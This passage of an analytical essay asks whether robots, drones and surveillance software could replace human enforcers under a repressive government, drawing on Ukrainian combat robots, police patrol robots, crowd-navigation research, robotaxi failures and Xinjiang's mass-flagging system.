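Almost all of these machines still depend on remote drivers. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally needs another operator, and cites a robot maker's estimate that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. In 2025 a robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days with no soldiers beside it. But a person controlled it remotely, and it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, according to *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026). *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) adds that aerial drones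 constantly watched the area around it.

Attacks without infantry are rarer and less reliable. The first reported attack of this kind took place near Lyptsi in late 2024, when dozens of ground robots and aerial drones destroyed Russian positions, according to the Kyiv Post. In April 2026 Ukraine's presidential office claimed that drones and ground robots had captured a position by themselves (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine clears Russian position near Kupiansk using only robots*). In November Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, but Russian drones defeated them (Axe 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Soldiers usually have to follow even a successful attack, because robots cannot yet clear buildings or hold a trench for long without help.

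Whether Ukraine has now done what Congress wanted by 2015 depends on what counts as a combat vehicle. Most of Ukraine's robots are small supply carts, which few people in 2000 would have counted. If they do count, the goal was feasible about ten years late, since fifteen thousand robots a year is more than the number of tanks and armoured carriers that most armies own.

### Soldiers who surrendered to robots

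In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its ground robots "for the first time in history" (Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers*). The attack also involved aerial drones. The Lowy Institute article gives the likely first case as January 2026, when three Russians surrendered to a single remotely driven robot near Lyman. The disagreement may be about whether the soldiers in the earlier case surrendered to the ground robots or to the robots and drones together.

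Other claims are harder to check. 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* notes that President Zelenskyy said a surrender had taken place but did not identify the mission. It adds that Russian soldiers have been surrendering to flying drones since 2022, so it is plausible that some would surrender to a ground robot. The defence minister's figure of more than 100 surrenders last winter covers all unmanned systems.

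In these cases the robots did not have to grab anyone, because the soldiers believed that the machine, or the person steering it, would kill them if they did not obey. This is the best evidence so far that an armed robot can make people submit. But the cases do not show how often the threat works, because Ukraine has good reason to publicise surrenders and little reason to publicise soldiers who hid from a robot or shot it. People also still have to take the prisoners into custody.

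### How accurate military forecasts have been

Despite the missed 2015 goal, military forecasts are not always too optimistic, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in roughly 2020. The forecasters included a defence analyst, a group of Army officers and a novelist. Ten senior Army scientists then scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Each forecast got at least four scores. When the scorers disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view, giving extra weight to specialists.

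The average score was 0.76, but the standard for success was low. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had put the technology on sale, used it even experimentally, or built a system that had passed its tests. Most of the assessors rated the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned as entirely true. The Uran-9's deployment to Syria would count as a success by this standard.

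Timing makes a big difference too. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted year, which for a 20-year forecast meant within six years either way. Only 14% of forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead succeeded.

The forecasts that Kott and Perconti assessed were also easier to get right than a list of promised robots would have been. Kott and Perconti left out vague predictions, and some of those they kept were predictions that something would not happen, for example that tanks would not get lighter. They did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed, which they acknowledged was a serious limitation. They also did not measure how many machines any army had bought, because they thought that depended as much on politics and war as on technology.

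The result is compatible with the failure of the 2015 goal because forecasters in the 1990s were often right about which machines somebody could build, while Congress had set a goal for how many the Army would use. A forecast that robots will replace riot police is more like the goal, since one working prototype would not end a ruler's need for human enforcers.

Kott and Perconti also found that forecasts about gathering, processing or disrupting information scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. If the pattern holds for coercion, forecasts about machines that watch people deserve more trust than those about machines that physically control them.

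## Small drones and other machines that met or beat their forecasts

Famous missed forecasts can make machines seem to spread more slowly than they do, because hardly anyone goes back to check a forecast that turned out too low. Small drones, factory robots and driverless delivery vans have all spread quickly. Forecasts for drones and factory robots go back more than a decade and can be compared with later counts.

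### Civil drones in the United States

Around 2011, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected 25,000 small drones in the country's airspace by 2020 and 30,000 by 2030, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Revises UAS Forecast Upward Significantly*. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* reports that nearly 1.14 million recreational owners had registered by the end of November 2020. Some had probably stopped flying, but the number of registered owners was about 45 times the number of drones forecast for that year, without counting commercial drones.

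The FAA made a similar mistake in 2012, when it forecast "roughly 10,000" commercial drones in five years (quoted in Schoffstall, 2013). According to JD Supra, there were 110,604 in 2017, 11 times as many. The FAA may have meant five years from when it first allowed commercial drone flights, but then the forecast would be even further off.

The FAA then overcorrected. In 2016 it expected Americans to buy seven million drones a year by 2020, including 2.7 million for commercial use (State Aviation Journal's *FAA Releases 2016 to 2036 Aerospace Forecast*). Commercial operators have to register each drone, and the FAA counts just over a million registrations from April 2016 to the end of 2025, fewer than half the number of drones it had expected operators to buy in 2020 alone.

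By 2018 the FAA was forecasting 451,800 commercial drones by 2022. That was over 40% too high compared with the number of registrations valid at the end of 2022 (about 317,000), but a third too low compared with the number ever made by then (about 680,000). Both counts are worked back from the FAA's monthly figures. The two counts were almost the same in 2017 but have since diverged, because a registration lasts three years. There were 424,000 valid registrations at the end of 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace.

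The FAA's forecast of 2.4 million hobby drones by 2022 was probably too high. The agency estimates that hobbyists had 1.59 million active drones in 2025, 11% fewer than in 2024. Its upper estimate, which assumes that everyone who registered still flies, is only 1.93 million.

The same agency was therefore far too pessimistic about drones in 2011 and far too optimistic five years later. Neither always adding years nor always subtracting them would have corrected both forecasts. The figures show how fast a cheap machine can spread when a person flies it, but they provide little evidence about autonomy because the FAA defines the aircraft it counts as remotely piloted.

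### Factory robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, publishes a forecast most years. Its members sell robots, which could give it a reason to forecast high.

| Made | Forecast | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 191,800 robots installed in 2016 | 294,300 | 53% more |
| 2017 | 3,053,000 robots in use in 2020 | About 3 million | Under 2% fewer |
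| 2018 | 630,000 installed in 2021 | 517,385 | 18% fewer |
| 2022 | Nearly 700,000 installed in 2025 | Over 600,000 | Up to 14% fewer |
| 2025 | 575,000 installed in 2025 | Over 600,000 | At least 4% more |

*World Robotics 2013* (2013) called its own forecast of robot sales in 2016 "rather optimistic", but actual sales exceeded it by half, according to IFR's *Industrial robot sales increase worldwide by 31 percent* (2018). China accounted for much of the difference, with a forecast of 38,000 robots and sales that IFR later reported as about 87,000.

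Part of that gap comes from a change in what the IFR counted. When it made the forecast, its Chinese figures left out robots from Chinese manufacturers, which had 31% of their home market by 2016. Without those robots, sales in China were still about 60,000, and the world total was 39% above the forecast.

Later forecasts were more often too high. IFR's forecast for 2021, in *Global industrial robot sales doubled over the past five years*, exceeded actual installations, though the pandemic may explain some of the shortfall. *World Robotics 2022* (Müller, 2022) forecast that installations would reach 600,000 in 2023, but they were only 542,000 in 2024 (IFR, *World Robotics 2025 report*, 2025) and did not pass 600,000 until 2025 (IFR, *Press Releases*, 2026).

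These errors are all much smaller than the FAA's error about 2020 or Musk's about robotaxis. The forecasts covered at most four years and were about a product that factories had been buying since 1961. Estimating how many more robots customers will buy is much easier than estimating when a new kind of robot will work. A forecast about robots that make arrests would be of the harder kind, at least until a government has bought some.

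Factories also still employ many people. Even in South Korea, which has more robots per worker than any other country, factories have only about one robot for every nine employees.

### Driverless delivery vans in China

China had about 10,000 driverless delivery vans in 2024 and 47,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the chamber of commerce BCCCI (2026). The 2026 fleet is roughly 12 times as large as Waymo's. An industry white paper described by Internet Info Agency (2026) puts sales in 2025 at about 22,000 and the fleet at over 30,000, which fits BCCCI's figures if sales rose sharply early in 2026.

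The vans' job is much easier than a driverless taxi's. Jiemian's *China Post orders record 7,000 driverless vans, Zelostech takes lead* describes vans that run on fixed routes or within logistics zones. Those in Qingdao have a top speed of 45 km/h, according to China Daily. The vans carry no passengers, so one that brakes too hard or waits ten minutes behind a parked lorry does little harm.

The published forecasts came after the boom had started, so the vans can't yet count as having beaten one. The brokerage Soochow Securities expected more than 100,000 vans by the end of 2026. To reach that from 47,000, companies would have to add nearly 18,000 a quarter, only slightly more than they seem to have been adding early in the year. The white paper's forecast of nearly 1.5 million sales in 2030 is much bolder. Even if sales reached the 89,000 it expected for 2026, they would then have to double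 every year through 2030.

### Parcel drones and attack drones

On 1 December 2013 Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, told *60 Minutes* that drones could be delivering parcels in four or five years. According to Associated Press' *Octocopter* (2013), the drones Amazon was testing had a range of about ten miles and could carry five pounds, enough for 86% of the items it delivered. Five years later the Associated Press called the forecast a "blown deadline", as Primetimer's *60 Minutes segment on Amazon promising drone delivery within 5 years* (2018) recounts. Amazon began delivering by drone to a few customers in California and Texas in late 2022.

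Small attack drones in Ukraine spread far faster. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year. An FPV drone carries an explosive, and its pilot steers it by watching video from its camera and usually crashes it into the target.

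Both are small electric aircraft that carry a few pounds for a few miles, so the difference can't be due mainly to problems with flying. The jobs differ in other ways:

| | Parcel drone | Attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Put a parcel down gently, fly home, repeat | Hit something once |
| Pilot | Nobody steers each drone | Usually one for each drone in the air |
| Losses the buyer accepts | Almost none | Every drone that hits and most that miss |
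| Harm to people below | Must be extremely rare | Often the purpose |

Bezos recognized that the hard part was making drones reliable enough that one "can't land on somebody's head" (The Washington Times, 2013). Amazon, however, said the main holdup was the FAA.

American commercial drones help to separate these explanations. They had the same regulator as Amazon, yet there were 11 times as many as the FAA had forecast. The usual rules required pilots to keep their drones in sight, which works for photography but not for delivering a parcel ten miles away. The FAA's rules therefore held Amazon back more than other drone users. But those rules existed largely because of the risk Bezos described, that drones could fall on people, so the regulatory delay was partly a reliability problem too. A government willing to accept that risk could ignore both the rules and the reliability problem.

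### How often attack drones hit and who steers them

Ukraine's defence ministry claimed 819,737 successful, video-confirmed strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month that year, or at least 2.4 million in total, which implies that at most about a third hit something. If they used all 4.5 million that the factories could make, the hit rate was 18%.

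This is a rough estimate. Bomber drones can return and strike again, which inflates the hit rate, and units earn points for confirmed hits, so they have a reason to claim as many as possible. A hit may also only damage its target. Still, three to six drones per hit is cheap for an army if each drone costs a few hundred dollars.

The ministry's claim that drones destroy over 80% of enemy targets means that drones do most of the damage. Other estimates support this, including one from the think tank CFR that puts drones' share of front-line casualties at 75–85%. The ministry's figure is not a hit rate, and drones could cause most of the casualties even if nine out of ten missed.

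Jamming causes many misses by cutting the radio link between pilot and drone, often in the last few hundred metres. Onboard guidance lets the drone finish the attack on its own. Defense One (2026) describes a module called the TFL-1, which takes over after a person has selected the target. It reportedly costs about $50 and makes strikes up to four times as successful. According to Trench Art, FPV drones began to use such guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

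Automated guidance has not replaced drone pilots. One Ukrainian company has reportedly delivered over 50,000 guidance modules, but at the 2025 rate that would equip only about a week's worth of drones. Other companies also make modules, so the total share of drones that have them is unclear. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that drones steering themselves could not yet hit moving trucks.

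Pilots can also avoid jamming by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which it unrolls as it flies, sometimes for many kilometres. The signal inside the cable cannot be jammed, so the pilot stays in control throughout. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reported in April that 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones used such cables. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, expects autonomous weapons to transform the battlefield by 2027. So far, autonomous systems have mostly controlled the last seconds of a drone's flight, after a person has found the target and decided to attack it.

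### What the successful machines have in common

Small drones have several advantages over robotaxis. They meet few obstacles in the air, they are cheap enough to lose, a person usually steers them, and their buyers tolerate failures. But the other successes don't share all of these advantages. Factory robots are expensive and work for 12 years or more, and delivery vans drive in ordinary traffic.

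Each successful machine has either a human pilot or a fixed task. Factory robots and Amazon's shelf-carrying warehouse robots repeat the same movements in spaces that engineers have arranged for them. A delivery van follows the same route every day. A hobbyist's drone does many different things, but a person decides what it does next. The makers of these machines either avoided the many rare situations or left them to a person.

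A human operator isn't enough to make a military robot succeed. The US Army's SWORDS robots had operators but never fired in combat, while Ukraine keeps ordering ground robots despite losing many of them. The buyer's tolerance for failure probably explains more of that difference than improvements in robot design do.

This explanation comes from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, so it is only a hypothesis. If it is right, coercive machines will spread first where the government doesn't mind losing machines or hurting the wrong people, and where either operators steer the machines or the task is as fixed as watching a gate.

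### Denying a street and holding it

Drones can already close a road without anyone occupying it. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian serviceman who said in July 2025 that Russian forces were hitting two or three vehicles a day on a highway near Pokrovsk. That was enough to force Ukrainian troops to carry supplies on foot.

Defense One goes further and says that Ukraine's drones and ground robots can "hold territory". In a war, that can mean killing anyone who enters. Holding a city street is harder, because a government has to let residents, ambulances and its own officials through while it keeps protesters out. A drone can't check papers, look inside a bag or open a door. It can order someone to stop, but it can't take hold of a person who keeps walking. It can only follow them, shoot, or drop something such as tear gas.

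Small drones also run out of power quickly, often in less than an hour, so guarding a street overnight would take several drones, plus people or machines to change the batteries. That is manageable for one street. Their lack of hands is a more serious limit, because building more drones doesn't fix it.

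## Police robots and robots among hostile crowds

Police forces have put robots on patrol, sent them into buildings where gunmen were hiding, and used drones to drop tear gas on crowds. These cases are the closest evidence about automated coercion because some of the people the machines encountered did not want to cooperate. Whenever these machines used force, a person was controlling them.

### The patrol robot in Times Square

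In September 2023 Mayor Eric Adams of New York introduced the K5, a 420-pound wheeled robot with cameras, to patrol the Times Square subway station at night. Police planned a seven-month trial in which the robot would "at first" have a human partner, according to Fortune (2023). But Police1 reports that two officers had to accompany it at all times. Adams suggested that the officers were there to stop vandals and promised that the escort would end with the trial.

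The police retired the robot in January 2024. Fox News' *Kind of scary* describes its deployment as a four-month pilot. A security officer said he had rarely seen it away from its charging point, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*. An opinion column, West Side Spirit's *Robot Cop in Times Square, a Fiasco from the Start*, describes a dozen officers guarding the switched-off robot behind metal barricades while protesters marched in the street above.

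The city leased the K5 for $9 an hour. American police officers earn an average of roughly $80,000 a year, or about $38 an hour, so at that wage the two officers protecting the robot cost more than eight times as much as its lease.

### Other patrol robots

The wage figure comes from 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, written with the non-profit outlet Proof News. Proof News found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. The table shows four of the trials.

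| Robot and place | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K5, Times Square | About four months | Retired; effect on crime unclear |
| K5, San Antonio airport, 2024 | One month | Trouble with scanning badges, communicating and finding its way |
| K5, a park in Dublin, Ohio | Under 10 months of a planned two years | Identified no crimes and led to no arrests |
| Three Daxbots, a parking garage in Salem, Oregon, 2026 | Three months | Complaints fell, perhaps because of new traffic-calming devices |

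Cities sometimes end a trial for reasons other than the robot's failure. Salem, for example, said it had no more money for robot security. But Knightscope, which makes the K5, seems to have concluded from its own business that robots alone are not enough. It bought a company that supplies human guards and now plans to sell guards and robots together.

Legal commentary has made these machines sound more capable than they are. In May 2025 Tokson wrote that New York had "recently deployed" the K5, over a year after the police had retired it. He also wrote that semi-autonomous police robots operate "without human input a majority of the time". That may be true of steering, because a K5 can move along a corridor without a driver, but it is misleading about labour, because the robot in Times Square occupied two officers whenever it was on patrol.

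### Robot dogs and the Dallas bomb robot

Robot dogs are more useful to the police, mostly in emergencies. New York's police gave up their first one in 2021 after a public outcry, and Adams brought robot dogs back in 2023. They carry cameras and can climb stairs, and New York's newer ones have an arm that can open doors. An officer tells the robot where to go, and its software handles balance and footing.

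In March 2024 the Massachusetts State Police sent a robot dog into a house in Barnstable where a gunman had barricaded himself. He knocked it over and then shot it three times, which disabled its communications. The robot had still shown the police where he was, and he had shot at a machine instead of an officer. But it could not arrest him, so officers used tear gas and arrested him themselves.

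The best-known use of a police robot to kill was in Dallas in July 2016. A gunman had shot five officers dead at the end of a protest and was holding out in a college building. After negotiations failed, the police attached an explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set the explosive off. The case shows that police can improvise a lethal machine in a few hours from equipment they already own. It is not evidence of autonomy, because people chose the target, steered the robot and triggered the blast.

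American politics has limited further use of this kind, though an autocrat would not face that obstacle. In late 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

### Patrol robots and humanoids in China

China has presented more police robots than any other country, but demonstrations are often hard to tell from routine duty. AnBot, a wheeled robot that a military university helped develop, began patrolling Shenzhen's airport in 2016. It carried an electric-shock device that an operator could trigger remotely. In December 2024, videos showed a large spherical robot rolling through Wenzhou beside police officers. Its maker said it could chase suspects and fire nets. Tokson mentions such robots but cites no case of one using force outside a demonstration.

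Humanoids followed in early 2025, when a small one walked with officers in Shenzhen and greeted passers-by, which was closer to advertising than to police work. Late that year Hangzhou put a robot at a road junction to signal to traffic and remind cyclists of the rules, a real but narrow job that involved no force. Around the same time UBTech won a contract to supply humanoids to a border crossing in Guangxi, mainly to guide travellers and carry out inspections.

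These machines could help a government watch people and give them orders. Their publicity shows people stepping aside or posing for photographs, so it provides almost no evidence about how the machines would cope with resistance.

### Tear gas from the air

Crowd control from the air is more advanced. In 2018 Israeli forces used small drones to drop tear gas on Palestinians protesting along the Gaza fence. Some protesters brought drones down with slingshots. The drones supplemented soldiers, who remained behind the fence throughout and used live ammunition.

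In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching from Punjab towards Delhi. The farmers flew kites to tangle the drones' rotors and smothered the canisters with wet sacks. The march did not reach Delhi, but concrete barriers and lines of police also blocked it, so it is unclear how much the drones contributed. The farmers camped near the state border for over a year. In March 2025 Punjab's police detained their leaders and cleared the camps with ordinary officers and heavy machinery.

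A drone can help disperse a crowd by dropping gas behind the front row, where officers on the ground may not be able to reach. This requires neither hands nor much accuracy. In both places, however, a pilot controlled the drone, people could return when the gas cleared, and within days or weeks they found cheap ways to interfere with it.

### Why robots freeze in crowds

A more basic problem for ground robots is moving through a crowd at all. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planning software rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

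The planners that freeze treat each person as an independent moving obstacle, predict where that person might be in a few seconds, and keep the robot out of that area. Suppose the area is a circle of one-metre radius around each person, and people are scattered at random with a density of ρ per square metre. The share of the ground outside all the circles is then e^(−πρ).

| People per square metre | Ground the planner considers safe |
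|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.2% |

A loose crowd has about one person per square metre, and a tightly packed one has more than two. The robot would run out of routes at densities well below these, because the circles join up and divide the safe ground into separate patches.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot could freeze even with exact predictions of where everybody was going. Two people walking side by side towards a robot in a corridor would probably move apart to let it through, as they would for a person. If its planning treats their paths as fixed, the robot will find no gap.

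The planner can solve this problem by modeling the cooperation. It considers sets of paths, each containing one path for the robot and one for each person nearby. It scores a set high if everyone follows a likely path, and near zero if any two of them get too close. In the best set, everyone usually gives way a little. The robot takes the first step of its path in that set, then looks again and repeats the calculation.

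In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested cooperative planning in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A robot had to cross six metres of floor, and it completed 488 runs using several planners. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler one that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

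Two details limit what the experiment shows. An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably made people more careful. The diners also hardly noticed the robot at first, so the researchers built it up to roughly the shape of a human torso, with a tablet for a face and a sun hat. The method worked among people who could see the robot and were willing to walk around it.

### Crowd navigation in 2025 and 2026

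Robots have since become better at moving through dense crowds, at least in simulation. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a planner for a space of three metres by three. It reached its goal without a collision 96% of the time with 11 simulated pedestrians and 86% of the time with 21, or 2.3 per square metre. The success rate of ORCA, an older planner that assumes people share the work of avoiding a collision, fell from 95% to 75%, even though ORCA had everyone's exact position and speed. Of the ten earlier methods listed in the paper, six had been tested with no more than one person per ten square metres.

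The results depend heavily on how polite the simulated people are. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, varied the average chance that a pedestrian who could see the robot would respond to it. When they reduced that chance from 70% to 30%, ORCA's success rate fell from 97% to 78%. The success rate of their own planner, trained on increasingly unresponsive crowds, fell only from 99% to 94%, but its collisions rose from 1% of runs to 6%.

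Simulated people may also make way for a robot more readily than real people do. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, reported that one planner had no collisions in a popular simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs when they tested it against recordings of real pedestrians. Recorded people cannot react to a robot that wasn't there, so this test overstates the danger. The risk among ordinary pedestrians is probably somewhere between the two results.

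Stopping does not make a robot safe if people keep walking into it. *TASC* (2026) simulated a robot among pedestrians who yielded only weakly. With ten pedestrians, about one run in six ended in a collision, and in most of these a pedestrian walked into a robot they could see. Adding a rule that stopped the robot whenever a collision was less than two seconds away raised the collision rate to 31%, and the robot ran out of time in another 14% of runs.

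One response is for the robot to work out who is ignoring it and give those people more room. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) reports that a real robot succeeded in all 30 trials, but the pedestrians were virtual and the researchers told the robot which of them would not react. They left judging this from live observation to future work. *HiCrowd* (2026) reduces freezing by having the robot join a stream of people, which would suit a delivery robot much better than a police robot that had to push a crowd back.

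Robots do worse in field tests than in simulations. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) reports a 6.7-kilometre test of a robot around a university campus in Munich, with about three people in view on average. In just under two hours, people had to take control 49 times, or once every 137 metres. The robot could not detect steps going down, which the researchers thought explained why takeovers were most frequent on pavements. The results were preliminary and the robot was a research platform, so a well-funded police programme could surely do better. But a demonstration would be much harder to navigate than a campus with so few people in view.

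### The jams of 4 July 2026

Robotaxis can get stuck in a crowd even when nobody is hostile. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the Independence Day fireworks in 2026. More than 30 Waymo robotaxis, under 3% of the company's cars in the Bay Area, became stranded in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). In a letter to the state, the mayor wrote that the cars had struggled with growing car and foot traffic even before the fireworks began, and later trapped public shuttle buses.

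Small (2026), citing the New York Times in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, reports that some drivers waited more than three hours. Waymo told Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*) that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion. Several cars ran out of battery power while waiting, and tow trucks had to remove them. At least two robotaxis drove over lit fireworks, and one caught fire.

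The cars also held one another up. At one junction a disabled Waymo left a line of other Waymos waiting behind it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers gradually realised that the robotaxis weren't going to move, and overtook them one at a time. The president of the local firefighters' union had complained about the same behaviour, saying that the other cars in a line "turn into paperweights" if the first one doesn't know what to do.

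Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches, so crowds do not always make its cars fail. This time the cars also faced road closures, fireworks and heavy traffic. A government that sent machines against an uprising should expect similar conditions, with a crowd trying to make them worse.

### People who obstruct machines on purpose

In July 2023 activists in San Francisco who opposed the spread of robotaxis began using traffic cones to immobilise the cars without damaging them. Their videos spread quickly. In February 2024 a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in the city's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and burned it. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned at least five more, and Waymo stopped serving the city centre. A passenger's presence does not always prevent an attack. *Waymo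 Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann 2026) reported that vandals attacked a car with a helpless passenger inside.

People do not need a political motive to obstruct or attack a robot. In 2015 the roboticist Dražen Brščić and colleagues reported that children in a Japanese shopping mall blocked a robot's path, insulted it and sometimes hit it. Polite requests to stop had little effect. The researchers got better results by having the robot predict when children were likely to cause trouble and move towards adults. This method would not work for a police robot facing a hostile crowd, because the adults would be hostile too.

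People have little reason to obey a robot's orders once they learn that nothing happens if they ignore them. A bystander in Tempe, Arizona, amused himself by outwitting a Daxbot that kept ordering him to leave. He told Proof News that the robots later stopped shouting at him and instead paused, looked at him and slowly moved on.

### Why adversaries make rare failures common

A machine's failure rate in ordinary use is its average chance of failing across all kinds of situations, weighted by how often each arises. Engineers can tolerate a situation that always defeats the machine if it almost never arises. But an adversary who can create that situation can make the machine fail at will, however rare the situation is in ordinary use.

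If a rare situation makes a robotaxi fail once in ten million miles, it causes a failure about once every 18 days across Waymo's fleet. If 100 people learned how to create that situation, and each did so once an hour for a day, they would cause 2,400 failures that day, about 43,000 times the natural rate. Failures would rise this much without the car getting any worse, and its record over hundreds of millions of miles would not have shown the risk.

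Adversaries also make each repair less useful. If engineers fix the ten most common failures, a crowd can switch to the eleventh. The engineers therefore have to fix every weakness that people can easily find and exploit. A trick that works on one machine will usually work on the rest of the fleet.

Protesters cannot exploit every weakness at will. Some depend on conditions they cannot create, such as a snowstorm, and others are hard to find without access to the machine. A government can also correct its software and identify people who interfere with its machines. But Waymo took about two weeks to correct its software after its cars entered closed freeway lanes, and a crowd may need to hold a square for only a few days. A ruler who kept the machines hidden until a crisis would give opponents less time to study them, but his engineers would not have learned how the machines fail among hostile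 people.

### Whether weapons would keep people away

The obvious reply is that people obstruct robotaxis because doing so is safe. A robotaxi yields to anyone who steps in front of it, and its owner badly wants to avoid hurting people. Far fewer people would walk up to a machine that might shoot them. Russian soldiers have surrendered to armed robots in Ukraine.

Fear of the robots might help them get through a crowd. The planners in the simulations did best when most people made way, and people usually make way for a machine that frightens them. Robots would also freeze less often if a government allowed them to hit people, because the software would no longer have to rule out every path on which the robot might touch someone.

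I think this reply is right about casual interference, since children and revellers would mostly leave an armed robot alone. It is less convincing for people who have already accepted the risk of being shot, as the protesters in Gaza had when they returned to the fence week after week. People can also obstruct an armed robot without standing next to it, using slingshots, kites or barricades.

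## Whether repression needs less reliability than consumer service

People can find ways to obstruct armed robots, but a government that doesn't mind hurting people could still deploy machines too dangerous for any taxi company to use. It might also have them years sooner, because it wouldn't have to make serious mistakes nearly as rare as a taxi company would.

Some mistakes would harm a ruler more than others. A machine can act against the wrong person, for example by reporting a shopper as a protester, or fail to do its job, for example by stalling in front of a barricade. A ruler might tolerate thousands of false reports and still lose power because machines stalled.

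### When it pays to act on a guess

Suppose a machine can either act against someone or leave them alone, and the chance that they are a real target is *p*. Acting gains the ruler *B* if they are a target and costs him *C* if they are not, so on average it is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is positive when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

*C* is the harm to the ruler. The victim's suffering counts only if it leads to harm for the ruler, for example through a lawsuit or a riot. A taxi company faces the same calculation when its car could pull into a gap in traffic, where judging the gap correctly saves a few seconds and misjudging it causes a crash. The values in this table are invented.

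| Who bears the cost | *B* | *C* | Act if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi company | 1 | 99 | 99% |
| Ruler who fears that a mistake could start a revolt | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Ruler who weighs successes and mistakes equally | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Ruler who hardly suffers from mistakes | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |

The formula itself is uncontroversial. The disagreement is about how large *C* is for a real government.

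### Searching a city for organisers

Software can be too unreliable even for a ruler who tolerates many mistakes. Imagine a city of 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 organise protests. Software searches everyone's phone and camera records, flags 90% of the organisers, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The resulting list contains 900 organisers and 9,990 other people. Only 8.3% of the people on it are organisers, because organisers are such a small share of the population. Software looking for a few fighters in a town would mostly pick out civilians for the same reason.

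A ruler who weighs successes and mistakes equally should not arrest everyone on this list. Even if each mistake hurt him only a tenth as much as each success helped him, his losses would slightly exceed his gains, 999 to 900.

A second check would help the ruler a lot. Suppose officers question everyone on the list, and they are as accurate as the software but make unrelated mistakes. They would pick out 810 organisers and about 100 others, so nearly 90% of the people they arrested would be organisers. At two hours per person, about 136 officers could do this in four weeks, so the ruler would still need human enforcers, but not many. However, officers who know that the software has flagged someone may simply accept the result.

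### Mass flagging in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, have worked from lists like this on a large scale. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines personal records from many sources and flags people as suspicious. According to a leaked bulletin from June 2017, described in the Irish Times' *China Cables*, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in six days. After checking them, officials sent 15,683 to what the government called education and training centres, criminally detained 706, and put 2,096 under surveillance. They had not yet resolved another 5,508 cases.

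Roughly ten million people lived in the area, so the system flagged about one in 400 of them in less than a week. The authorities had detained or interned two-thirds of the people on the list, and 89% of those whose outcomes were reported. The newspaper's claim that the authorities thought almost everyone on the list deserved detention or internment fits the cases with reported outcomes, but it is too strong for the list as a whole.

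It is much more likely that the officials applied a very loose standard than that the software found 16,000 dangerous people in a week. Another leak supports this reading. The Intercept (2021) reports that a police database labelled former residents as terrorists after they applied for political asylum abroad.

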